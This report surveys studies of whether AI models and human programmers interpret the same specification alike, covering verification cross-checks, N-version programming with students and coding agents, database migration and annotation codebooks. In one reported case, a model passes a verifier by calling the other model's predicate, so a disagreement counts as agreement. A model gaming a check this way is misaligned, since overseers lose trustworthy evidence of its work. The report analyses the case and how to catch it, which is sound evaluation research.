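The result for the two newer models is harder to interpret. Their 34.4 percent agreement is well below the 59.3 percent baseline, but that baseline comes from running GPT-4.1-mini against itself. Maji didn't run GPT-5.6-luna or GPT-5.4-mini against itself, so the results don't show whether combining the two lowered agreement or whether each would have disagreed with itself about as often under the two prompts.

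Three full runs gave almost the same average for this pair, 34.3 percent with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Individual trials were much less stable, with only 51 percent falling into the same category in all three runs, compared with 72 percent in the same-model baseline. An operator could predict fairly well how often these two models would agree, but not on which trials. Much of their disagreement seems to come from readings that change between runs, rather than from each model consistently interpreting the specification in its own way.

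The study has no answer key, so its results don't show which model was right when they differed. They also don't show what would happen with models from different companies or with a formal source text. The criteria were written in ordinary medical prose, and ambiguous prose can cause disagreement that a formal text would prevent.

### Proofs that show too little

In an earlier version of the experiment, Maji gave both models a list of facts already extracted from the text. The verifier accepted 50 of 52 trials at the first attempt. The list had settled every question on which the models could have differed, so this apparent agreement did not show that they read the text the same way. The same thing could happen if an operator has one program summarise a contract and then sends the summary to agents from two vendors. The agents' agreement would be little evidence of how either reads the contract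 itself.

In the main experiment, one success came from a shortcut. GPT-4.1-nano was the implementer for a trial whose specifier had found constraints on age and body mass index. Its method had to satisfy this condition:

`eligible == MatchSpec(age, bmi)`

and the only instruction in the method was this one:

`eligible := MatchSpec(age, bmi)`

The method calls the specifier's predicate and returns the result. The condition then holds whatever the predicate contains, so the verifier correctly accepts the method. But a comment in the code stated that the implementer had found no numerical thresholds in its own reading, so the two models had disagreed. Although the implementer never saw the thresholds, it could still call the predicate because the condition named it.

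Maji found the case by searching each successful method for a call to `MatchSpec`. Removing the case lowered agreement for that pair from 14.3 to 13.2 percent. One case does not show how often models do this, and the search would miss less direct routes to the same result. A more robust safeguard would be to have each model write its formula without access to the other's before giving both to a solver.

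Other successes were weaker than they looked. In one trial, the specifier and the implementer used different names for the same measure of sleep apnoea, so they could be compared only on body mass index. The trial still counted as an agreement. In another, mutation testing showed that the agreed predicate contradicted itself, so no patient could qualify.

### Opposite readings of an empty word

The experiments so far vary the model or the prompt. Dai and colleagues varied the formal language and found that this can change how a model reads a specification.

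One method is designed to stop a model from making the same mistake twice. For each task, it cuts a model's first attempts at a specification into fragments and uses them to build two small languages. Both languages can express all of those attempts but divide them up differently, so renaming the symbols isn't enough to turn a formula in one into its counterpart in the other. The model then formalizes the task in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language. This reduced repeated mistakes a little. When two attempts on a HumanEval+ task were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25 percent of the time within one language and 22 percent across two. On LiveCodeBench, the figure fell from 10 to 6 percent.

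One task, HumanEval/154, is to check whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, appears inside the first. The rotations of "abc" are "bca" and "cab". The description doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. One could argue for yes, because an empty string appears inside every string, or for no, because a word without letters has no position at which a rotation could start.

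Qwen3.6-Flash first formalized the task 30 times in the ordinary language of SMT solvers. The largest group of equivalent specifications contained 13 of the 22 usable attempts and gave yes for an empty second word. Another group, of two attempts, gave no. Eight of ten attempts in the first of the two new languages shared the reading that gives no, while all ten in the second gave yes.

The benchmark's reference program returns yes, but the specification leaves the decision open. A tester who had used only the second language would have seen all ten formalizations match and might have concluded that the text was clear. But the agreement came from how that language led the model to phrase the problem. Models from different vendors might likewise agree because they write in the same notation, or disagree because each tends to use a different one, even if they understand the English the same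 way.

Dai and colleagues noticed this single case, with one model, while examining results by hand, so it can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are. It does suggest that operators could check for them with little effort by having each vendor's model formalize a contract in two notations and looking closely at any clause whose meaning changes.

### Specifications recited from memory

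A model can also write a specification from what it learned in training instead of from the material it was asked to formalize. A team working on the tool Specula describes an example in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group of operating-systems researchers. The team asked Claude to specify Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data on several servers. The specification was to be in TLA+, a formal language that engineers use for systems in which many computers or processes act at once.

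Claude's specification was grammatical, and TLA+'s model checker ran it without trouble. But the team recognised that Claude had copied out the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which contains very little about how Etcd works.

The benchmark SysMoBench tests models' specifications by comparing them with records of what real systems did. Models receive the source code of eleven systems, so the material they translate is already precise. In one case, Claude Sonnet specified how servers in a system called ZooKeeper elect a leader. When a ZooKeeper server receives a new vote from a peer, it replaces that peer's old vote. Sonnet's specification instead added the new vote to a set and kept the old one, a common textbook pattern. If a peer switches its vote from A to B, the real server holds one vote from that peer but the specification holds two, so a later vote count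 can be wrong.

Sonnet's specification also had servers ignore any message from a later election round than their own. Real ZooKeeper servers move up to the later round and then process the message. They do this in every election, so the specification ruled out normal behavior.

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and other vendors showed the same pattern. Nearly all scored close to 100 percent on grammar, but the latest leading models averaged about 46 percent on matching the recorded behaviour and 41 percent on satisfying the properties the system should have. Scores on those properties ranged from 16 percent to Gemini 3.1's 81 percent.

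The article doesn't compare the models' specifications with one another, but they could agree merely because the models recited the same source. If two vendors' models both reproduced the Raft paper instead of describing Etcd, a solver could find their specifications equivalent, and each specification might keep its meaning when translated into English and back. Only a comparison with Etcd itself would reveal the error.

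The low scores came from models working without tools. According to the SIGOPS article, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore a system's code, are already good at this work. The team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks for behaviour and properties on the current tasks. The behaviour marks cover only what happened in the recorded runs. In one run, the system never used a particular kind of lock, so the benchmark could not check that part of the specification.

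## Programs written independently from one specification

A program shows how its author read a specification much more fully than a handful of answers does, because a tester can run it on as many inputs as they like. If several authors independently write programs from the same specification, the tester can run them all on a million cases and see where their outputs differ.

Engineers have used N-version programming, which dates from 1978, to build safety systems for decades. N teams each write a program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them give. If three programs each fail on one case in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on about three cases in a million. But the teams work from the same specification, and if they misread it in the same way, the majority will be wrong.

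### Twenty-seven students

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption by having 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal version of the Launch Interceptor Program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether two consecutive points are more than a given distance apart. It then combines the results into a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15 values and a decision on whether to launch, for a total of 241 yes-or-no outputs.

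The specification is written in English with exact inequalities and a glossary, so it is as formal as structured technical rules but has no formal semantics. Another research group had found ambiguities while using an earlier version, and Knight and Leveson rewrote the text with those in mind. Students could email questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the text, everyone received the answer.

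Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from a reference implementation's. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases.

Some programs will fail on the same case by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and all failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails on a given case and that exactly one fails are:

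P₀ = Π (1 − pᵢ)

P₁ = Σ pᵢ · P₀ / (1 − pᵢ)

A coincident failure occurs when two or more programs are wrong on the same case. Its probability is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that no program fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. If the programs failed independently, about 127 coincident failures would be expected over a million cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The students' 27 programs produced 1,255, and on two cases, eight of them failed together.

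Programs by students with different teachers still failed on some of the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program also failed on all 323. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. But programs with the same fault did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification required programs to compare numbers to six significant digits, and at that precision the results can differ. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, yet it made more than one program fail on the same case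 only eight times. Counting coincident failures can therefore miss much of what programmers have in common.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the original specification and AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems running 23 models. Each model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, which gave 69 configurations. They used the same 200-test screen as in 1986.

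| Agent system | Models | Programs attempted | Programs admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Cursor's Composer | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | 15 | 13 |
| Codex | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini | Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | 15 | 8 |
| OpenCode | Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma | 18 | 10 |

Of the 21 configurations that dropped out, 12 never produced the required program and five produced one that crashed immediately. Only four gave a wrong answer on the 200 tests.

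On the million cases of the main experiment, the 48 admitted programs produced 429 coincident failures. If their failures were independent, about 115 would be expected. The observed number is 3.7 times that, compared with almost ten times for the students. This lower ratio does not show that the agents' failures were closer to independent, because one very unreliable program accounts for most of the overlap expected by chance. Without that program, the expected number would be about 31, and the observed number would still be 429.

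The number of programs that failed together is more informative. Of the students' 1,255 coincident failures, 551 involved only two programs. In the repetition, the published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs were all wrong on the same 419 cases, and two others were both wrong on the remaining ten. These numbers exactly reproduce the majority-voting results that Ron and colleagues report. The 18 programs include all three languages and come from more than one agent system, so programs from different vendors shared a mistake in reading or applying the specification.

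Codex was an exception. None of its 11 admitted programs failed on any of the million cases, while 18 of the other 37 admitted programs had the shared fault. The difference is too large to dismiss as luck, even though each configuration ran only once and programs by the same model are not independent trials. OpenAI's models seem to have handled this part of the specification better than several of the other models.

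Two trading agents need their programs to match, and two programs can differ only on cases where at least one of them fails. Admitted programs failed on an average of 387 cases in a million, so two picked at random give the same 241 outputs on at least 99.92 percent of cases on average. This is very high agreement for programs from different vendors, although the experiment had no control to show how much of it came from the specification. The figure applies only to random inputs, not to inputs a counterparty picks to trigger the shared fault.

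### Why 200 tests missed the fault

A program that is wrong on 419 cases in a million will usually pass 200 random tests:

(1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

The screen therefore had about an 8 percent chance of catching each program with this fault. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 7,200 random cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

### A circle around three points

The 419 shared failures come from two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 is true if the data contain three points, a set number of places apart in the sequence, that cannot all lie within or on a circle of a given radius r. Three points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃) fit in such a circle if it has some centre (a, b) for which

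(xᵢ − a)² + (yᵢ − b)² ≤ r² for i = 1, 2, 3

The simplest way to check this is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points and compare its radius with r. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a triangle, the two circles are the same unless one angle is above 90 degrees, in which case the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter and the circumcircle is bigger.

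The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit in a circle of radius r = 2.2, because a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) passes through the first two and contains the third. Their circumcircle, centred on (2, −1.5), has a radius of 2.5. A program that compares this radius with r wrongly concludes that the points do not fit and that condition 9 is true.

Ron and colleagues print part of a Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that makes this mistake. The program first checks that no two points are more than a diameter apart. In the example, the longest distance is 4 and the diameter is 4.4, so the points pass. The program then computes the circumcircle anyway and rejects them.

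This basic mistake caused only 419 failures in a million cases, for two reasons. It changes the result for a set of three points only when r falls between the two radii. Condition 9 is also true whenever at least one set of three points doesn't fit, so a wrong result for another set doesn't change the outcome.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous". The circle rule is better described as hard, because the text asks whether a circle can contain the points and never requires the circle to pass through them. The programs consistently apply the wrong test, so this report classes the fault as a shared misreading of a clear rule. The models plausibly defaulted to the circumcircle because it is the standard textbook circle for three points, but the experiment can't confirm this because nobody examined how the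 models arrived at their code.

### Two ways to measure an angle

The other kind of disagreement involves conditions 3 and 10, which test whether three points bend away from a straight line by more than ε, an input. Each condition is true if the angle at the middle point is smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε.

Two rays from a point form two angles, one on each side, which add up to 2π. The specification's glossary notes that one can measure clockwise or counterclockwise and that "either can be used in this problem". This is correct in exact arithmetic, because an angle θ is smaller than π − ε exactly when the angle on the other side, 2π − θ, is larger than π + ε.

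But the specification also requires programs to compare numbers with a function called REALCOMPARE, which considers only the six most significant digits. Suppose that θ is 0.049999 and ε is π − 0.05:

| Angle measured | Its value, to six digits | Threshold, to six digits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.0499990 | π − ε = 0.0500000 | Smaller, so the condition is true |
| 2π − θ | 6.23319 | π + ε = 6.23319 | Equal, so the condition is false |

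The two values in each row differ by one millionth. Six significant digits are enough to show that difference when the numbers are near 0.05, but not when they are above 6.

The reference implementation in the 2026 experiment measures the angle in the first row. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle in the second row, and Ron and colleagues recorded failures where the results differed. These failures are probably the ten coincident failures not due to the circle fault.

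It is hard to call Gemini's programs misreadings of the specification, because the glossary allowed their choice of angle and they used the required comparison function. Either angle conforms to the specification, but the two give different results in these borderline cases, so the specification does not determine the correct result. If the reference had measured the other angle, Gemini's programs would have been right on these cases and the programs now counted as correct would have failed.

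A "failure" in these experiments is therefore only a difference from how the reference program's writers read the specification. Knight and Leveson had good reason to trust their reference program, which had already run on several million test cases, but they accepted that all 28 programs might share an undetected fault. In their opinion, none of the students' common faults "involve ambiguity, inconsistency, or deficiency in the specification". They may have been right about those faults, but the angle problem shows that an ambiguity can survive careful revision, because each sentence is clear by itself and the conflict appears only when a program applies both.

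### What voting can and cannot remove

Some supporters of N-version programming did not welcome Knight and Leveson's result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had described their work inaccurately. They concluded only that N-version programming might still work but might be less reliable than theory predicts if the theory assumes independence.

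The 2026 results support both parts of that conclusion. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 admitted programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures in a million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. About 68 percent of groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of programs.

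This benefit doesn't require knowing which programs are faulty. But if the same programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged only about 0.3 failures. Nearly all the remaining failures come from the circle.

If 18 of 48 programs have the circle fault, it contributes 18/48 × 419, or about 157, to the mean of 387 failures per program. A group of three gets the circle wrong if at least two of its members have the fault, which is true of 31 percent of groups, so the fault still contributes about 131 failures after voting. Voting removed almost all of the other 230 failures per program, which were mostly peculiar to one program, but reduced the failures from the shared misreading by only a sixth.

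A majority vote favours the more common reading, so if 30 of the 48 programs had shared the fault, voting would have raised the share of wrong verdicts on these cases from 63 to 69 percent.

Voting is also less useful for trade than for safety. An operator who controls all three programs can accept the majority's output, but two firms with one agent each have no majority when their agents disagree. Even if each firm runs its own group of three, the two groups may reach different majority readings.

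Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

The Launch Interceptor experiments each used a single specification, and one difficult geometric condition dominated the second experiment. Nogueira and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks in July 2026. Twelve models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. The problems are in ordinary English but have precise requirements. The researchers left out six problems that allowed more than one correct output, so their results provide little evidence about ambiguity.

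They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then simulated votes among the rest and counted a group as successful on a problem only if its majority passed every test. To separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the programs, they calculated:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

R_single is the average reliability of the group's members, R_vote is the reliability of the group's vote, and R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the members failed independently. If voting raises reliability four percentage points above R_single, and would raise it ten points if the members failed independently, effectiveness is 0.4.

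For groups of three, effectiveness was 0.43. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90, and groups of five reached only 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44. Groups of three differed according to what their members had in common:

| What varies | Same for all three programs | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

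Using different models helps most, which suggests that some mistakes are specific to each model, but it gives less than half the benefit that independence would. The most reliable combination of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. As with Codex on the Launch Interceptor, choosing a good model helped more than combining several.

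Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, which required working out how values on a grid connect, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Comparing only the failures would have made these programs seem much more varied than they were, as with the students who compared cosines.

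Other shared failures came from weak programming rather than from misreading the problem. On one task, many programs used a slow method where a direct calculation was available, and they ran out of time on large inputs. The figure of 0.43 therefore includes both shared misreadings and shared weaknesses in programming, and the study does not separate the two.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

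These overlaps may not disappear as models improve. In multiple-choice tests, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if both were accurate overall, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

On a set of questions answered by 71 models, many of them commercial, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. A difference of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. On a larger set covering 349 models, coming from the same company had a greater effect than a one-standard-deviation difference in accuracy.

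Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programs, where stronger models failed on less similar sets of tests. The findings are compatible because two strong models may rarely fail on the same case and still give the same wrong answer when they do. How often models fail on the same case matters more to an operator who wants a group of programs to outvote its faulty members, while how often they then give the same wrong answer matters more to one who uses a model to review another's work.

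Models also make similar errors on tasks that are not multiple-choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where models make rough numerical estimates, the correlation between different models is 0.59. At that level, averaging 30 models' estimates is about as useful as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Tieman and Markou found that even the pairs of models whose writing differed most shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

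These tasks don't involve a specification, so they show a general tendency but can't be used to estimate how often two models will misread the same rule. The multiple-choice results also depend on an answer key, which can be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked at a test of more than 12,000 questions that 37 models had taken. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. For six of those questions, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

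Faulty answer keys could make accurate models look more alike than they are. Two models that answered every question with a correct key correctly would be marked wrong only where the key was faulty, and they would often give the same answer there. This probably explains only part of what Kim and colleagues found, since Bradley considers such questions exceptional. It is still a good reason to recheck a reference implementation when programs from several vendors differ from it in the same way.

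## Agreement with and without the specification

The Launch Interceptor experiments had no control condition in which models worked without the specification. In their study of database migration, Grynets and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks with and without a specification. The models agreed about equally often either way.

### The migration experiment

Each task, or unit, is a piece of Oracle database code that a model has to rewrite for PostgreSQL. The researchers began with 1,802 Oracle scripts and matching PostgreSQL versions, kept the 981 pairs that ran on both systems, and used 75 of them in the main comparison. Their specification is a set of 18 documents of structured technical rules.

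Each panel kept the same models in every condition, so a change of models could not explain a change in agreement. One panel had two models and another had three. The paper names its models only for an earlier pilot, so it is unclear which vendors' models produced the main results.

The researchers loaded each output into a fresh PostgreSQL 16 database and recorded whether it caused an error. They also compared the outputs decision by decision, for example on whether a routine became a function or a procedure. No language model did any of the judging. These are the results in percent:

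| Measure | Panel | No specification | Partial specification | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output that loads | Two models | 72.0 | 87.5 | 97.3 |
| Output that loads | Three models | 60.0 | not run | 88.0 |
| Agreement | Two models | 83.2 | 72.6 | 79.7 |
| Agreement | Three models | 83.1 | not run | 83.8 |

In an early run, the researchers mistakenly left all the rules for procedural code out of the specification. They kept this partial version as an extra condition.

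The full specification clearly helped the models write code that PostgreSQL accepts, but it did not noticeably increase their agreement, which rose by 0.7 points in one panel and fell by 3.5 in the other.

Code that loads can still behave incorrectly. On a separate set of 20 procedural units, about 97 percent of the output loaded, but only between two and six units behaved exactly as they did on a live Oracle database. The researchers also ran 42 probes that compared the data from migrated code with the data from Oracle. Nineteen probes matched with the specification, and the same number matched without it. The specification changed only how the code failed. With it, the number of probes with wrong data fell from 11 to 7, while the number with missing tables or other objects rose from 2 to 6.

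### Shared defaults and ignored rules

The models already agreed on about 83 percent of decisions without the specification, so adding it could raise agreement by at most 17 percentage points. It raised agreement by almost nothing. To see why, Grynets and colleagues sorted the decisions into those the specification settles, those where it offers options, and those it doesn't cover.

None of the settled decisions showed a measurable gain in agreement. On some, such as which error codes to use, the models agreed completely without any rules because they shared the usual industry default. On others, such as the types of a routine's parameters, the models often didn't follow the specification's rule.

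Agreement on one decision fell from 89 to 52 percent when the models received a rule that listed options for it. Without the rule, the models mostly chose the same default. The list led them to consider alternatives but gave no basis for choosing the same one.

The partial specification lowered agreement from 83.2 to 72.6 percent, perhaps for a similar reason. Its rules may have moved the models away from a shared default on one decision without settling the decisions that depend on it.

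Adding more rules did not reliably solve these problems. It worked when a new rule chose between several plausible defaults, but not when the rule contradicted a strong default. In a repair test, showing each model its own error messages a single time cut errors from 85 to 46 and cost three cents. A comparable addition to the specification cost 41 cents and met none of the three preregistered predictions.

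### Agreement without compliance

Models can agree more because they follow a rule less often. Under version 0.2 of the specification, one model followed a particular rule 57 percent of the time and another followed it 20 percent of the time. In version 0.2.1, the researchers moved the rule into a decision table. The models' outputs then differed less often, so the researchers recorded the change as a success. When they later measured compliance, it had fallen to 50 percent for the first model and 3 percent for the second. They concluded that the models agreed more because both were ignoring the rule, although the first model still followed it half the time.

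This result made the decision table look like a bad place for a rule. An experiment that changed nothing except the rule's position found the opposite. Two models each migrated 31 units three times, and the researchers measured how often they wrote string parameters as the rule required:

| Position of the rule | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Not in the specification | 19% |
| In a closing paragraph | 23% |
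| In both places | 34% |
| In the decision table | 42% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from one model. Its compliance ranged from 38 to 78 percent across the four versions, while the other's stayed between 3 and 6 percent. The averages imply that the 78 percent came with the rule in the table. In that version, the two models must have differed on at least 72 percent of the parameters, compared with at least 32 percent when the rule was absent. Putting the rule in the table therefore improved one model's compliance but probably reduced agreement between the two.

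Grynets and colleagues also suggest that stating a rule twice weakens it, because compliance was lower with both copies than with the table alone. That difference is only eight points and may be due to chance.

*SpecPath* (2026) also suggests that presentation matters. It tested coding agents on the same contract with different revision histories. Average success hardly changed, but in more than a third of the cases that agents got right from the direct version, they failed under at least one equivalent history. Some of these failures probably had nothing to do with the history, since each extra run gave the agent another chance to fail.

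Following a rule doesn't always help either. One rule in the migration specification was to use PostgreSQL's native arrays, which models tended to do anyway. But the example beside the rule led them to replace a valid kind of declaration with one that PostgreSQL rejects. They wrote no invalid declarations without the specification and ten with it, all of which a compliance score would have counted as successes.

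### How much the results vary between runs

Grynets and colleagues first ran each condition once and assumed that a repeat would change the results by about five points. They then tested this assumption by repeating 25 of the units three times, with and without the specification.

For each decision, the paper subtracts agreement without the specification from agreement with it. Between identical repeats, this difference varied by a median of 14.4 points. Agreement within a single condition varied by about eight points, and the difference varied more because it includes the noise from both conditions. For one decision, the specification appeared to raise agreement by 23.3 points in one repeat and lower it by 9.3 in another.

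The researchers then compared their earlier claims with the spread they had measured for each one:

| What the specification seemed to improve | Gain in points | Spread in points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on input and output parameters | 3 to 5, later 11.3 | 32.7 | Withdrawn |
| Agreement on the level of raised messages | 6.7 | 16.5 | Withdrawn |
| Agreement on what a routine returns | 18.7 | 20.3 | Withdrawn |
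| Agreement on function or procedure | 17.4 | 12.3 | Kept |
| Share of output that loads | 25 | about 13 | Kept |

The gain in agreement was larger for what a routine returns than for the choice between function and procedure, but only the smaller gain survived, because that choice varied less between runs. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no settled decision improved. Presumably the researchers did not count the choice between function and procedure as settled.

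As a rough guide, they advise against relying on effects below about 14 points with 25 units, or 8 points with 75. By this standard, the changes in overall agreement under the full specification are well within the noise. The 10.6-point fall under the partial specification is above the limit, but still in the range they consider exploratory. Because of the noise, the experiment also can't rule out a real gain of a few points.

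### Why the pilot had looked better

The pilot had been much more encouraging. In it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each migrated three of Oracle's sample databases under the specification, and they agreed on every decision that the specification determines.

The ordinary migration program ora2pg made the same choices without the specification. It could match the rules this well only if they mostly describe standard practice, so its agreement was an early sign that the models might not need the specification either.

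The pilot had no run without the specification to check this. Its only control loaded the Oracle code into PostgreSQL almost unchanged, which produced 78 errors and no tables. That showed that the databases needed real translation, but not where the models had learned to translate them. The sample databases also required few decisions about procedural code.

An early run on a larger set of units was similarly misleading. The models showed 97 percent agreement on error codes, though they had never received the document that sets those codes. The agreement seemed to be an effect of the specification until the researchers discovered the omission.

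The main result may not apply to specifications with less conventional rules. Moving from Oracle to PostgreSQL is a common task with many established solutions, so a specification adds little. The study also covers only one specification, written for a fictional organisation, and at most three models at a time.

Grynets and colleagues were testing their own specification, so they had more reason to hope it would work than fail, which makes their negative findings more credible. But they chose which decisions to compare, and other decisions might have given the specification more opportunity to help.

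### Other comparisons with a control

Few studies can separate the effect of a specification from what models would do without one. Another migration study, *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), acknowledges that it couldn't, because its models received a fixed checklist of Oracle features instead of a specification for each unit. *Build-and-Find* (2026), which tested whether agents could recover design decisions from a codebase, included a control in which agents received only the questions and no code. These agents still scored highly.

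In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison across vendors. They asked two Anthropic and two OpenAI models to add a feature to a small web application. The task left one of six choices open, such as whether to return a task's identifier as a number or as a string. When there was no similar code to copy and no rule to follow, all four models had the same default for each choice and used it in 359 of 360 runs. If a specification had required those defaults, the models would have appeared to follow it almost perfectly even if they had never read it.

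Zhu and colleagues then tested whether a written rule could change the models' choices. In one experiment, all the existing code returned identifiers as numbers, and the researchers wanted strings. These are the numbers of runs, out of 15, that produced working code with strings:

| Guidance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A code example | 0 | 15 |
| A written rule | 15 | 14 |
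| Both | 15 | 15 |

GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet agreed completely without guidance. With the rule, they still agreed completely, but on strings instead of numbers. The code example made them disagree completely, because GPT-6 Sol followed it and Sonnet followed the existing code. An operator who measured only agreement would have thought that the rule did nothing and the example did harm.

Across all the settings in this test, 59 of 60 runs with a written rule succeeded, compared with none of the runs without guidance. Compliance was much higher than Grynets and colleagues measured, probably because the rules in this test were easier to notice. Each was a short instruction in the task description that explicitly took priority over the existing code, whereas the migration rules were part of a long set of documents.

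A specification can help more when the parties start with different defaults. Chacón Sartori (2026) tested an extreme case in *The Specification Gap*, using Anthropic's Claude models. Two agents wrote different parts of the same program, with one told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. The combined programs passed 58 percent of their tests on average when the agents had detailed descriptions of each part, and 25 percent when they had only each part's name and inputs.

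This result shows that the extra detail helped, but not that it helped mainly by making the agents agree. A single agent writing the whole program also did worse without the detail, falling from 89 to 56 percent, so the gap between one agent and two stayed at about 30 points. An automatic check for incompatible data structures gives more direct evidence about agreement. It found an average of 1.0 conflicts per program with the full descriptions and 1.6 with the shortest ones.

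Codebooks, which are researchers' instructions for classifying texts, provide another comparison. They are usually written in prose, and their categories often have no industry standard. In one test, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replaced a codebook with one with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, but two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

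Human agreement can also come from outside the text. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for classifying how politicians claim credit for decisions at European summits. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably developed shared habits that the codebook didn't record, much as the migration models shared industry defaults.

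A specification can also work well for one vendor's agent and badly for another's. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini received a migration specification produced by Amazon's Kiro. Only 2.33 percent of Gemini's output was valid SQL, the language that databases use. Such a low figure suggests that Gemini could hardly use the specification at all, rather than just reading a few rules differently. Rewriting the specification for Gemini helped substantially.

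### Using disagreement to find gaps

Disagreement between models can show where a specification needs work, although agreement reveals little about it. In the migration pilot, comparing the models' outputs helped the researchers find 12 gaps in the rules. Three of these gaps led to code that PostgreSQL rejected. In one case, a model gave a column a different numeric type from the key it referenced. Each of these errors came from only one model and had escaped human review, and adding one rule eliminated it.

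He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement more systematically. Six models from several vendors applied an early codebook to 6,595 statements from tutoring sessions. For each statement, the researchers calculated a disagreement score:

D = −Σ p·log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum covers all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. The score is 0 if all six models choose the same label and 1 if they all choose different ones. It is 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels and 0.61 if they split evenly among three.

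Experts labelled statements with high scores and explained their reasoning, and a model used the explanations to revise the codebook. Models using the revised codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for a codebook that experts had spent six months improving by hand. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without expert input made them worse. The models' disagreement helped locate the difficult cases, but someone still had to decide what the rule should be.

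Because a disagreement may come from a model's mistake, Tai and Li propose reading five to ten affected documents before changing anything. The reviewer decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the reference label is wrong, the wording is defective, or the case needs a new rule. Tai and Li revise the wording only if most of the cases show the same defect. In their tests, some revisions helped both Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, while others helped only one of them.

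A single disagreement between two vendors' models is also weak evidence of a gap if the models' own answers often change between runs, as GPT-4.1-mini's did in Maji's clinical-trial experiment.

Searching for disagreement between models misses any gap that they all fill in the same way. The six choices that Zhu and colleagues studied were all open, but the models disagreed in only one of 360 runs.

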